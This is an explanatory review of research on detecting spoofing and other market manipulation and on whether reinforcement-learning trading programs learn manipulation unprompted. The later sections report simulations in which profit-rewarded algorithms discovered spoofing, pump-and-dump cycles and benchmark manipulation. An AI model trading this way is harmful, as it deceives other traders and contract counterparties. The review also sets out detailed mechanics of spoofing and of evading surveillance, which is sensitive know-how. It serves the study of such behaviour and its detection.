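Catching the five manipulative sequences that the detector misses would raise the share of alerts that are right only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms would help much more. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 honest sequences.

Accuracy, the percentage of sequences a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless here because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the detector in the table.

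Koduru, a student at Stevens Institute of Technology, simulated a market with spoofers and trained a detector by reinforcement learning. The detector used price changes, volume imbalance, volatility and the cancellation rate. It was about 99% accurate, but its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *r* as 2*Pr*/(*P* + *r*), was zero, meaning that it made no correct detections. Koduru also gave descriptions of the market to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked whether somebody was spoofing. It never answered yes. Today's models are much stronger, so this result reveals little about them, but a single snapshot of the market would still omit the sequence of events that makes up a spoof.

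Surveillance teams can partly solve this problem by counting alerts for each trader. With the detector in the table, an honest trader who sends 1,000 sequences will trigger about ten false alerts and rarely more than 20. A trader who spoofs in 100 of 1,000 sequences will trigger about 104. The two are easy to tell apart, even though most individual alerts are false.

That works only if false alerts fall roughly at random. If a market maker's normal price updates resemble spoofing, they will trigger the same alert all day. Someone who spoofs twice a month will never stand out, which may be another reason why most of the traders in the prosecuted cases had repeated the conduct thousands of times.

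It also explains why nobody knows how much manipulation surveillance misses. In the example, five manipulative sequences are among the nearly 990,000 that the detector did not flag. An auditor picking sequences at random would have to read about 200,000 of these to expect to find one, and might not recognize it.

### Learning from known cases

A supervised classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled, in this case as manipulative or honest. It can combine many weak signs of manipulation in ways that a person writing rules might not think of, but labelled examples are hard to find.

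*Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets* (Do and Putniņš, 2023) used prosecuted cases as its examples of manipulation. These labels are about as reliable as one can get, since investigators have studied each episode in detail. But there are few such cases, and they include only people who were caught, so a detector trained on them learns the patterns of past spoofers who repeated themselves and left evidence.

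The examples labeled honest are also a problem, because nobody has checked them. Suppose a market has 100 spoofers and prosecutors have caught five. A data set built from the court records would label the other 95 as honest. A detector that correctly flagged all 100 would seem to be wrong about 95 of them, while one that had memorized the five known cases would get a perfect score.

Labelled examples of manipulation are rare because fraud makes up a tiny share of any sample and labelling is expensive, since an auditor normally has to examine the trades. Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia cite these reasons from an earlier study by Golmohammadi and others in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*. Golmohammadi and others also warned that some classifiers score above 90% largely because manipulated examples are so scarce. More careful comparisons of methods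 could show only small gains, as in a 2009 study of manipulation in Turkey, where machine-learning methods scored 56% and ordinary statistical techniques 54%.

Weak supervision gets around the shortage of reliable labels by using unreliable ones that are easy to produce. In *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing*, a simple program first labels suspicious sequences, and a neural network learns from these labels to summarize the state of the order book as a list of numbers. An expert then judges some of the flagged sequences, and the system ranks new alerts by how similar their summaries are to those of the sequences the expert has judged. The results are preliminary, but the approach makes sense because an analyst with 10,000 alerts and time for 200 mainly needs to know which to read first. However, because the network learns from the simple program's labels, it may miss kinds of manipulation that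 the program was not designed to find.

*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) deals with layering, in which each false order can look ordinary on its own. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar summaries to examples with the same label and different summaries to examples with different labels. This helps the network separate manipulation from honest trading, but the method still needs labelled examples.

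### A detector trained on a simulated market

Researchers who simulate a market know which orders are false because they wrote the spoofer's program. Veryzhenko and colleagues trained their detector on data from such a market. It had 1,000 traders who followed a share's underlying value, 100 who followed buying and selling pressure, and one who spoofed about five times a day. Over 50 simulated days, the market produced 10.8 million orders, of which 43,877 were labelled as spoofing.

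They used nearest neighbours, one of the simplest machine-learning methods. Each order becomes a point with five coordinates: its price, its size, the bid-ask spread at the time, whether it is a limit order, and whether it is to buy or sell. To classify a new order, the program finds the three closest points in the training data and takes the majority label. They trained it on two-thirds of the labelled orders and tested it on the rest.

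The detector caught 98.6% of the spoof orders and wrongly flagged six honest orders in a million. If one order in 10,000 were manipulative, these rates would produce about 99 true alerts and six false ones per million orders, so most alerts would be correct even though manipulation is rare.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would do so well on a real exchange. The spoofer always did much the same thing, placing very large orders at prices where they were unlikely to trade, so the detector only had to learn one habit of one program. The numbers also suggest that the test was easier than it looks. Five attempts a day for 50 days make 250 attempts, or about 175 labelled orders for each. Many of these were probably near copies of one another. Unless the researchers kept each attempt entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part, the program could often find the answer to a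 test question among its training examples. (The study also puts the detector's overall accuracy at 99.375%, although its two error rates imply more than 99.99%.)

Veryzhenko and colleagues then ran the detector on 1,499,445 real orders for shares in Air France-KLM from June 2016, and it flagged 39. At the error rate from the simulation, about nine of these would be false alarms and the other 30 would be manipulation. But nobody has labelled which of the real orders were manipulative, so all 39 could be innocent, and the detector could have missed any number of manipulative ones. A final table in the study lists 38 correct detections and 14 errors, but its entries add up to exactly the number of simulated orders in the training data, so it can't be a test on the real ones.

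They suggest the detector could improve by training repeatedly on its own labels for real orders. That seems risky unless a person checks the labels. If the detector wrongly labels some kind of false order as legitimate, the next version will learn the same mistake.

### Looking for the unusual

Anomaly detection needs no examples of manipulation, because the program learns what ordinary trading looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit. *Computational intelligent hybrid model for detecting disruptive trading activity* combines three standard tools. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal examples. A Gaussian mixture model describes them as several overlapping clusters and gives a low probability to a point far from all of them. A hidden Markov model represents the market as moving between unobserved states and estimates how likely a whole sequence of events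 is.

Such a program can in principle catch a trick nobody has seen before, but most unusual trading is not manipulative. A surprise profit warning, a broken program and a pension fund changing its whole portfolio can all produce trading that looks stranger than a careful spoof. If spoofing is common in the training data, the program may learn to treat it as normal.

A narrower approach is to work out what a spoofer would have to do, and look for signs of that. Tao, Day and colleagues took this route in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*. In their simplest example, someone wants two shares that would cost $21 together if bought now. In the next period the price rises or falls by a dollar, so the pair will cost $23 or $19. If a rise has probability *p*, waiting costs 19 + 4*p* on average. A false sell order reduces the chance of a rise to *p*′ but has a probability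 *q* of trading, in which case the spoofer loses a dollar by replacing the share. The average cost is then

19 + 4*p*′ + *q*.

If *p* is 0.5, *p*′ is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1, waiting costs $21.00 and spoofing costs $20.70. The full model covers orders of any size at any price level and calculates the most profitable false order. From that order, it can predict how a spoofed order book should look.

The detector relies on the spoofer eventually having to trade. It measures imbalance as the buying side's share of the order volume in the book, with each price level given its own weight. Suppose both sides have a weighted volume of 500 shares, so the imbalance is 0.5. A false offer that adds 1,500 to the selling side lowers the imbalance to 0.2. After the spoofer buys and cancels the false offer, the imbalance returns to about 0.5. For every market order, the model uses the imbalance just after the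 order to predict what it would have been just before in a spoofed book. The detector then checks whether the actual imbalance just before the order was closer to that prediction or to the usual value.

It compares whole sets of values using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average shift that turns one set into the other. If the imbalance before a purchase is normally 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and the latest values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2.

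Tao and colleagues applied the method to several shares on exchanges run by TMX, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange. The data had no labels, so they could show how the measure behaves but not how often it is right. The model also assumes a single spoofer in a single market and an order book that recovers at once. A detector like this is useful for flagging moments that deserve a closer look, but it can't distinguish a spoofer from someone who bought just as a large honest seller cancelled an order.

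In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a neural network on data covering every individual order at a cryptocurrency exchange. The network predicted how the price would probably move after a new order, given the order's size and its distance from the best price. They then calculated, for each large order, whether a trader could have expected to profit by placing it as a spoof. This was true of 31% of the large orders submitted between 4 and 7 December 2024.

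Nearly a third of large orders could have served as profitable spoofs, but nobody knows how many did. If an exchange used the result as an alert, its analysts would have far too many orders to investigate. The result could still help them rank alerts from other systems, since a false order that can't make money is less likely to be deliberate. Fabre and Challet also found that a detector has to account for an order's distance from the best price, which earlier methods often ignored.

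### Inferring what a trader wants

The law defines spoofing by the trader's purpose, so it would help if a program could infer that purpose from the trading record. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program attempts this by searching for a reward that would make the trader's actions sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and learns actions from it.

Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) tested the idea in *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies*. They estimated a reward for each trader in a simulated version of the S&P 500 futures market, then used these rewards to tell high-frequency traders from others, and were right more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than separating spoofers from market makers, because high-frequency traders behave very differently from other traders and both groups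 were common in the test.

The main obstacle is that several purposes can explain the same actions. Suppose an investigator considers two possibilities. An honest trader, who wants both a small and a large order to trade, would cancel the large one right after the small one trades 30% of the time. A spoofer would do so 95% of the time. If the trader cancels in ten cases out of ten, the evidence favours the spoofer by a factor of

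(0.95/0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 100,000.

Even if only one trader in 10,000 is a spoofer, the ten cancellations make the odds about ten to one that this trader is one. But a market maker might also cancel 95% of the time, because each trade changes how much inventory it wants. The ten cancellations don't help distinguish such a market maker from a spoofer. The investigator needs a situation in which the two would act differently, such as when somebody starts to buy from the large order at a good price.

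### Manipulation across several markets

A trader can post false orders in one market and profit in another, for example by using a share and an option on it, or the same share on two exchanges. Each exchange then has only part of the evidence. Each broker also has only part of it if the trader uses more than one. A clearing house, which settles the trades, often knows only which broker each trade came from.

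Partial records can also make honest traders look suspicious. Someone who wants 100 shares quickly may bid for 100 on each of three exchanges and cancel the other two bids once one trades. If they do this repeatedly, each exchange sees them cancel two out of three orders on average, while the complete record shows that they bought the 100 shares they wanted each time.

The Consolidated Audit Trail was supposed to close this gap for American shares and options, and it mostly does. It leaves out futures, which the CFTC regulates. If a trader posts false orders in S&P 500 futures and trades a fund that follows the same index, the CFTC has the futures records and the SEC has the fund records. In March 2026 the two agencies signed an agreement that experts expect to speed up data sharing, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*.

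### What regulators run now

Exchanges and self-regulatory organisations do much of the daily surveillance and were early users of machine learning. Nasdaq gave the 750,000 figure in 2019 while introducing a deep-learning system for its main American stock exchange. The system learns partly from the decisions of Nasdaq's analysts, which provide far more labels than court cases do. Each label is an analyst's opinion, however, so the system will learn the analysts' blind spots as well as their skill. FINRA had added deep learning to its surveillance for manipulation by 2022.

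The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, seems happy with this division of labour. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Selig (2026) argued that modern markets are too complex and fast for government agencies to oversee alone.

The CFTC is also developing its own tools. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Selig said the agency was making up for limited resources partly with AI, including agent-based tools that support surveillance, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). In October, he told an audience in Washington that the agency was building AI to police the markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

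It is hard to judge how much progress the CFTC has made. At the time of the April hearing, its staff was 20% smaller than in late 2024, and its official inventory of AI systems listed only three uses. When a member of Congress asked for details, Selig mentioned Microsoft's office software and tools that could help staff spot things faster. In its 2027 budget proposal, the agency requests 650 full-time positions and an extra $11 million for its data division. FedScoop reports Selig's claim that the agency is running better than ever but gives no figures on how much manipulation the new tools have found.

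AI could make a smaller staff more productive. A language model can read the history behind an alert, check the news and draft a summary in seconds, which would save most of the ten minutes per alert in the example above. It would be less useful if the agency used it to generate more alerts and had fewer people to review them.

Other regulators are moving in the same direction. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on 4 December that agencies are using AI to monitor communication and exposures, meaning how much firms stand to lose if markets move. Monitoring communication may well be more useful in spoofing cases, because chats and colleagues' testimony did much to establish traders' intent in the prosecuted cases. But a program that had learned to spoof by itself would leave no such chats.

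## Can a trading algorithm learn to spoof without being told to?

The spoofers in most simulated markets had little to learn about how to spoof. Gu and colleagues, for instance, programmed theirs to post a large false bid and let it learn only the price of the share it was really selling. It would be more worrying if a program that was given only ordinary orders and a reward for profit learned to combine those orders in a way that misled other traders.

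### A manipulative move supplied in advance

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a spoofer as a reinforcement learner. The trader builds up holdings of two futures contracts, A and B, while prices rise. A two-row, three-column grid represents the possible holdings. Buying A moves the trader up a row, buying B moves it one column to the right, and the goal is the top right corner. The top middle square is blocked because too few people are willing to sell B at that point.

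The trader can make one of four honest moves (buying or selling either contract), make a manipulative version of any of them, or do nothing. A manipulative purchase of B opens the blocked square and blocks the one below it. An honest trader needs four moves to get from the top left corner to the top right (down, right, right and up), while a spoofer can go straight across the top row in two.

Manipulative moves were among the best choices in most squares when each carried a one-point penalty, but none were when the penalty was 4.53 points. That is only just high enough, because the honest and manipulative routes are equally good at a penalty of 4.52 if the goal gives one point at every later step. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well than penalizing it. Even when manipulative moves shifted the blockage only one time in ten, some remained among the best choices, though mostly where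 they pointed the same way as the honest route.

The model shows how a fine could deter a spoofer, but it can't show that a program would discover spoofing on its own. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues labelled certain moves as manipulative and decided what those moves would do, and the grid contains no other traders to mislead. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make the same objection in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. The agent also didn't learn by trial and error that the moves worked, because the model was solved with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from a complete description of the rules.

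### A market maker with ordinary orders

Cartea and colleagues removed the ready-made manipulative moves. The fullest version of their model is in the thesis by García Arenas. A market maker acts at regular intervals, say once a second. Its policy depends only on its inventory, *q*, which is negative if it has sold shares it still has to buy back, and on whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy.

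The algorithm chooses among seven actions. On either side of the market, it can post a small limit order for one unit at the best price, post a large limit order at that price, or send a market order for one unit. It can also do nothing. Any limit order that hasn't traded disappears before the next decision.

The large order earns no more than the small one, because at most one unit of it can trade in the model. But it can tilt the book, because other traders add buy orders while a large buy order is visible and need time to adjust after it disappears. The model therefore assumes that the book is buy-heavy at the next decision with probability 1 − κ, where κ is the chance that the large order fails to tilt it.

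The reward at each step is the change in the market maker's wealth minus a penalty for the inventory it is left with, α*q*². The number α expresses how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. A limit order that trades earns half the bid-ask spread, *s*/2, and a market order costs the same amount. If a limit order to buy has a probability *p* of trading, its expected reward is

*ps*/2 − α[*p*(*q* + 1)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

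The best policy maximizes the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less.

García Arenas defines manipulation as a sequence of these actions rather than any single one, because a large order that vanishes brings no advantage by itself. A market maker with too many shares posts a large buy order that tilts the order book toward buying, then offers shares for sale at the next step. If it has too few shares, it does the reverse. In most spoofing the false and genuine orders are in the book together, but here the genuine order follows the false one.

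It is debatable how much the list steers the program toward spoofing. The designers never mention spoofing to the program, but they give it a large order that always disappears after one step, so it only has to find one two-step sequence.

### Why buy shares when you already have too many?

Suppose the market maker holds two units of Apple shares in a sell-heavy book and acts once a second. The average spread in the Nasdaq data was 1.167 cents, so each limit order that trades earns about 0.58 cents. A sell order has a 10.5% chance of trading in the next second, and a buy order has a 22.0% chance.

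In the following second, a sell-heavy book that is left alone stays sell-heavy 42% of the time, becomes neutral 37% of the time and becomes buy-heavy 21% of the time, which gives a sell order an average chance of 13.2%. If a large buy order has made the book buy-heavy, the chance is 19.1%. Over two seconds, three possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected number of trades | Expected income (cents) | Expected sum of squared inventories |
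|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order, then sell order | 0.24 | 0.138 | 7.00 |
| Small buy order, then sell order | 0.35 | 0.205 | 9.74 |
| Large buy order, then sell order | 0.41 | 0.240 | 9.54 |

The large buy order is better than the small one in both respects, because it is just as likely to trade and makes the later sale easier. Compared with two sell orders, it brings in 0.10 cents more but adds 2.54 to the squared inventories. The market maker therefore does better by manipulating the book if α, its penalty on squared inventories, is below 0.10/2.54, or about 0.04 cents, and by just selling if α is higher.

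The same calculation shows why a narrow spread discourages manipulation. If the spread were half as wide, every trade would earn half as much, and the market maker would manipulate only if α were below 0.02 cents. With no spread, the large buy order would add inventory and earn nothing.

The full model looks further ahead than two seconds, but the trade-off is the same. For a market maker with too many shares, the best action changes as α rises. At first it is a small buy order, then a large buy order, a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell, although some of these stages may be missing. If α₀, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the values at which the best action changes, the best policy manipulates when

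α₀(now) < α < α₁(now) and α₁(next) < α < α₃(next),

where "now" is the current state and "next" is the state after the large order has tilted the book. In other words, the same α must favour a large buy order now and a sell limit order a moment later.

García Arenas proves that such values of α exist under four conditions. First, sell orders must be most likely to trade in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Second, a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. Third, a large order must make the intended tilt more likely and both other outcomes less likely. Fourth, a technical condition requires the chance of selling in a buy-heavy book to be close to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one. If some of these conditions fail, manipulation can still be the best policy,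 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

There is also an upper limit, above which a market maker with too many shares never manipulates:

α = [(*p*ᵇ − *p*ᵃ)*s*/2 + *s*/*m*] / [*p*ᵃ(2*q* − 1) + *p*ᵇ(2*q* + 1)].

Here *p*ᵇ and *p*ᵃ are the probabilities that a buy order and a sell order trade, and *m* is the smallest of the probabilities that the book normally moves from one of its three conditions to another or stays in the same one. The limit is proportional to the spread and falls as inventory grows, but it is very loose. In the Apple example it is about 4.2 cents, roughly a hundred times the break-even value for two seconds.

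### The test on Nasdaq data

García Arenas checked the conditions against the April 2023 order book records of the six Nasdaq companies described earlier. To estimate how likely an order was to trade, García Arenas added an imaginary order for one unit to the back of the queue and checked whether it would have traded before the next decision. Decisions were spaced five seconds, one second or half a second apart, which gave 18 combinations of company and interval.

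The conditions on the chances of trading held in all 18 cases, so for every company there was a range of α in which the best policy manipulates the book. The technical condition failed only for Microsoft at half a second, so it is unclear what happens in that case when the book is neutral. Manipulation still occurred after several changes to the model, such as adding a fixed end to trading, a trend in the share's value, orders at three price levels, or large orders of which two units could trade.

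These results assume that a large order always tilts the book. For the theorem to apply at one-second intervals, a large order would have to tilt the book more than about 60% of the time for Apple and 94% for Cisco, whose book rarely switches between buy-heavy and sell-heavy. Based on the average queues, a typical Apple book would need more than 600 extra shares to become buy-heavy, and a typical Cisco book more than 2,000.

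Nobody sent such orders, so the data can't show how often they would have worked. As explained earlier, the measured chances of trading probably overstate the effect of a false order. The model also depends on the tilt outlasting the order that caused it, which seems plausible for half a second but less plausible for five seconds.

### When the market maker wants the false order to trade

A spoofer's worst outcome is normally for its large order to trade by accident, but García Arenas found that this isn't always so for the market maker in the model. One can check by comparing the market maker's expected future reward if the large order trades with its expected future reward if it doesn't.

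With Amazon and Cisco shares, the answer depended on α. A market maker with a strong aversion to inventory, but not strong enough to make it avoid manipulation altogether, does better if the large buy order doesn't trade. The order's only purpose is to make the book buy-heavy, which helps the market maker sell the shares it already has. A market maker with little aversion to inventory does better if the order trades, because it earns half the spread on the purchase and can then sell more quickly in the buy-heavy book the order created.

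In the two-second Apple example, the market maker welcomes a trade whenever α is below 0.06 cents, which includes every case where manipulation is worthwhile. But the example covers only two seconds, and a market maker may have to hold the third unit for much longer. The full model includes the cost of holding it, so some market makers in that model would rather not buy.

In 2023, Cartea and colleagues called both kinds of behaviour spoofing. The thesis uses the word only for cases in which the market maker prefers the large order not to trade, and calls the wider category quote-based manipulation. For the Nasdaq result, the theorem covers only the wider category. The evidence for spoofing in the narrower sense comes from calculations for particular companies and inventories.

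The American ban on spoofing in futures requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades. It therefore fits badly when a market maker chooses a large order over a small one only to tilt the order book, but still wants the large order to trade. That market maker seems to pass the practical test for an honest trader, who is pleased when somebody accepts an order. European law covers this case more easily, because a misleading signal about demand can be enough to count as manipulation.

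The argument that the large order has no honest purpose depends on the rule that only one unit of it can trade. On a real exchange, someone could sell the market maker all 600 shares. A firm with plenty of capital might post a large bid because it wants to buy that much, so a large buy order followed by a sell order wouldn't prove spoofing. But a firm that wanted one share and very much did not want 600 could hardly say that it wanted its order to trade.

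García Arenas also argues that the American ban misses orders set to expire automatically, because nobody cancels them. A court might disagree, since the judges in the Coscia case looked at whether there was any situation in which the trader wanted the large orders to trade, and an expiry time could serve the same purpose as a cancellation.

### When two learning market makers meet

Two programs that learn to tilt the book might interfere with each other. García Arenas simulated a cautious market maker, with α at 0.01 cents, and a tolerant one, with α at 0.001 cents. Each sees the state of the book but not the other's inventory. If they post large orders on opposite sides, their effects cancel out and the book behaves as usual.

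In one version, each market maker works out its best policy as if it were alone, and the two then trade in the same market. In another, they start from those policies and keep learning together through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly updates an estimate of each action's value in each state. They sometimes try random actions, and training ends when neither policy has changed for 100,000 steps in a row.

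The thesis's figures for a market maker trading alone seem to be under the wrong headings. Two columns whose headings refer to different market makers with different inventories agree almost exactly for all six companies, and two columns that should agree do not. The table below puts the figures in what is evidently the right order. It shows the average number of manipulative sequences that the cautious and the tolerant market maker each carried out in 50 one-second steps.

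| Company and starting inventory | Each alone | Together, trained separately | Together, after joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, none | 25.2 and 29.3 | 27.0 and 29.6 | 22.5 and 29.2 |
| Amazon, four units each | 14.9 and 18.5 | 17.1 and 19.0 | 12.7 and 19.3 |
| Cisco, none | 33.0 and 36.5 | 37.1 and 37.1 | 20.1 and 36.5 |
| Cisco, four units each | 13.9 and 11.6 | 14.7 and 12.6 | 0.0 and 13.0 |

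Market makers that trained separately manipulated slightly more when they traded in the same market, because each could exploit an order book that the other had tilted. García Arenas reports that they manipulated less if they started with the same inventory, but that conclusion seems to come from the misplaced columns.

After the two market makers learned together, the cautious one manipulated less and the tolerant one manipulated about as much as before. With Cisco shares and four units each, the cautious one stopped completely. García Arenas calls this coordination, though the two exchange no messages. The cautious market maker lets the tolerant one tilt the order book and then trades on the result. This also keeps their large orders from cancelling each other out.

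That would be awkward for a regulator, because a program could profit from manipulation without posting any false orders. But when both market makers started with no inventory, they manipulated less in total after learning together than they would have alone, for all six companies and all three intervals. Both began with policies that already manipulated the book, so the experiment doesn't show two programs discovering the tactic together. The model also leaves out competition between their limit orders, although real market makers at the same price compete for a place in the queue.

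The table also shows a problem with the whole model, in which false orders work equally well however often they are used. A market maker that trades alone and starts with no inventory carries out a manipulative sequence at least every other second. If a real firm did this all day, other traders would soon notice that large orders kept vanishing and would stop following them. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, by contrast, false orders lose their effect as they become more common. García Arenas acknowledges that other traders may adapt, and suggests remeasuring the chances of trading and rechecking the conditions. The April 2023 figures may therefore be a fair guide to what the first such program would gain, but not to what programs would gain if many firms used them.

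### Would a real program find the best policy?

The theorem concerns the best policy and assumes that the learning algorithm finds it, so it applies to any algorithm that does. But a program that learns from its own trades first has to detect that manipulation is profitable, and the gain is small compared with the random movement of prices.

In the Apple example with α at 0.01 cents, the large buy order followed by a sell order is better than two sell orders by about 0.08 cents. In the model, the share price moves up or down by a cent every second, so the change in the value of two units over two seconds has a standard deviation of about 2.8 cents. A program would need about 11,000 trials of each plan before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Comparing the two plans in one state would therefore take about 12 hours of trading, or nearly two full days on an American exchange.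 A firm could spare that much time, but it might not be able to afford the losses from thousands of experiments in other states.

García Arenas expects firms to do most of their training offline for this reason. Whether a program learns to manipulate depends on what it trains on. If it trains on a recording of past orders, the other traders can't react to its large orders, so it can't learn that tilting the book works. It could learn this from a simulation in which other traders respond to the book. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) mentions one such case, in which a program rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel limit orders. Firms would normally want a more realistic simulator because it makes training more useful, but it also makes a program more likely to learn to spoof.

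## Can an algorithm learn to profit by moving prices with real trades?

Unlike a spoofer, who hopes that nobody accepts its large order, a trader who pushes up a price by buying has to pay for the shares and then sell them again. Selling pushes the price back down, so this strategy normally loses money. It can be profitable if other traders join in after the first purchases, if the trader has a separate bet on the price, or if many small purchases move the price further than one large sale. Researchers have built simulated markets with each of these features and let programs look for profits in them.

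### Pumping up a market of trend followers

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tests whether a program would learn to manipulate the market if its builder gave it no trading strategy. The program trades a single stock alongside 900 ordinary traders. At each of 800 moments, it can buy one share at the ask, sell one at the bid or do nothing, so its plan is a list of 800 choices.

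A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, looks for the most profitable list. It starts with 10,000 random lists, simulates the market once with each and keeps the best 400. It replaces many of the others with combinations of two good lists, changes some of their choices at random and runs the simulations again. Mizuta repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations. He counted shares left at the end at their underlying value, so the program couldn't profit just from a high final price.

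The ordinary traders predict the next price change from the underlying value, the recent trend and chance. Mizuta gave each trader random weights, of up to 1 for value and for chance but up to 100 for the trend. Take a trader with half the maximum weight on each. If the price has just risen by 1% and now stands 1% above the underlying value, this trader expects a further rise of about

(50 × 1% − 0.5 × 1%)/51 ≈ 0.97%.

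In other words, most of these traders barely care that a share is overpriced as long as it has been going up.

The best list took advantage of this. The program bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The price then kept rising for a while, though the program bought little, because the trend followers were now buying. Finally, the program sold its shares to them at the higher prices. This is a pump-and-dump, and Mizuta had not suggested it to the program in any way.

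Mizuta then repeated the search using backtesting, the usual way firms test a strategy, with recorded prices that the program's trades couldn't change. In the best list from this search, the program mostly bought shares when they were cheap compared with their underlying value, and there was no manipulation. Both searches had the benefit of hindsight because every run repeated the same random numbers, so the difference must come from the program's effect on the price. This supports the argument that a program can only learn to manipulate a market that reacts to it.

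The experiment shows less about how easily programs would learn to profit by moving prices in practice. Mizuta ran the search only once. A fixed list of 800 choices also can't respond to anything, so it would be useless in a market with different random numbers. Mizuta reasonably argues that one success is enough to show that such learning is possible, but the traders in this market were unusually easy to influence.

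### Losing on the shares to win on a contract

A manipulator can profit even if no other traders follow it, as long as it makes its money elsewhere, such as on contracts tied to a benchmark. A benchmark is a published number, such as a share index or an interest rate, used to calculate what the parties to a contract owe each other. The most notorious example is LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other, which was used to set interest on more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks reported the figures used to calculate it, and some reported false ones. Reformers therefore wanted benchmarks calculated from real trades, but a trader can still move such a benchmark by making trades.

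As Zhang (2019) points out, the contracts that depend on a benchmark are often much larger than the trades used to calculate it. A trader with a large contract may therefore gain from moving the price with fairly small trades.

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated such a trader. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a security, one unit at a time, for 10,000 time steps. Its underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and nobody can own or owe more than ten units. The benchmark is the average price of all the trades. The manipulator also has a contract linked to the benchmark, so its total profit is

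trading profit + ψ × benchmark,

where ψ is 40 if it wants a high benchmark and −40 if it wants a low one.

Suppose ψ is 40 and the manipulator buys ten units for 1,000 more than each is worth. It loses 10,000 on these trades but makes a profit overall if they raise the benchmark by more than 250, or a quarter of one percent.

In this first version, Shearer and colleagues wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves. The manipulator prices its orders as an ordinary trader would, then shifts those prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helps its contract. The ordinary traders can also choose among five strategies, which differ in how readily they accept another trader's posted price. The researchers looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching, and simulated each combination at least 50,000 times.

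They did this at three levels of volatility and information, for a manipulator that benefited from a higher benchmark and one that benefited from a lower one. In all six cases the manipulator chose the shift of 2,500. It earned less from trading than it would have without manipulating, but the contract more than made up the difference.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose actions. They report the same pattern of gains and losses. Such a program can learn to trade shares at a loss without being instructed to, because its reward includes the contract, which can gain more than the share trades lose.

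The ordinary traders benefit, because the manipulator buys from them at high prices or sells to them at low ones. They have no reason to complain to the exchange, unlike the rival trader who complained about Gregg Smith's spoofing. The people on the other side of the contract lose, and they may not trade in this market at all. The market also works less well, because some units end up with traders who value them less than others do.

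SEBI's allegations against Jane Street describe much the same arrangement, with losses on bank shares and larger gains on options. But the simulated market is very small. The manipulator sends about one order in eleven, and there are no arbitrageurs to trade against a distorted price. Moving the average would take far more money in a large market.

The researchers also gave the program its contract. A real program could learn this tactic only if its reward covered both the shares and the contract. If a firm trained one program to trade shares and another to trade options, and rewarded each for its own profit, neither would be rewarded for losing money to increase the other's profit.

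### Can a price be moved profitably with nobody to follow?

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, began with a market like Mizuta's. They trained a small neural network to trade for 2,000 days among 20,000 retail traders who tended to buy after prices rose. The network started with cash equal to a quarter of the value of all tradable shares. Unlike Mizuta's list, it responded to the price, its own holdings and other conditions.

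In 20 test runs, the network earned an average of 37.7% over about nine cycles of manipulation. In a typical cycle, it bought for 26 days, pushed up the price for 38, sold over the next 130 and waited for 28. Simple strategies lost money in the same market: 3.9% for buying after rises, 1.6% for buying after falls, and 33.4% for buying and holding.

The rules allowed the network to push up the price by buying from itself (wash trading), and some of the training included a bonus for completing cycles. Neither aid seems to have been essential. When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trades on the price, the trained network earned 39.7%, compared with 36.7% in the same test with the effect included. A network trained without the bonus still completed between 6 and 11 cycles.

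Surprisingly, the retail traders hardly mattered. Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to a few equations and found cycles of almost the same size with no retail demand. The cycles depended instead on the rule for price impact, under which the price moves with the square root of each day's demand. The sustained cycles disappeared with linear impact, where doubling the demand doubles the price change.

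This finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests, because it comes from the simplified equations and not from a network trained under linear impact. It also concerns sustained cycles rather than profit, and networks with slightly less capital than the equations require for such cycles still made money in the full simulation. The finding still suggests that a program could profit from the shape of price impact alone, without fooling anyone.

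### Dynamic arbitrage

Economists have a name for such a profit. In a definition that Huberman and Stanzl published in 2004, a dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades that ends with as many shares as it began with and makes money on average, purely because of how the trades move the price. If *v*ₜ is the number of shares bought at step *t* (negative for a sale) and *X* is the cash at the end, the two conditions are

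Σ*v*ₜ = 0 and E[*X*] > 0.

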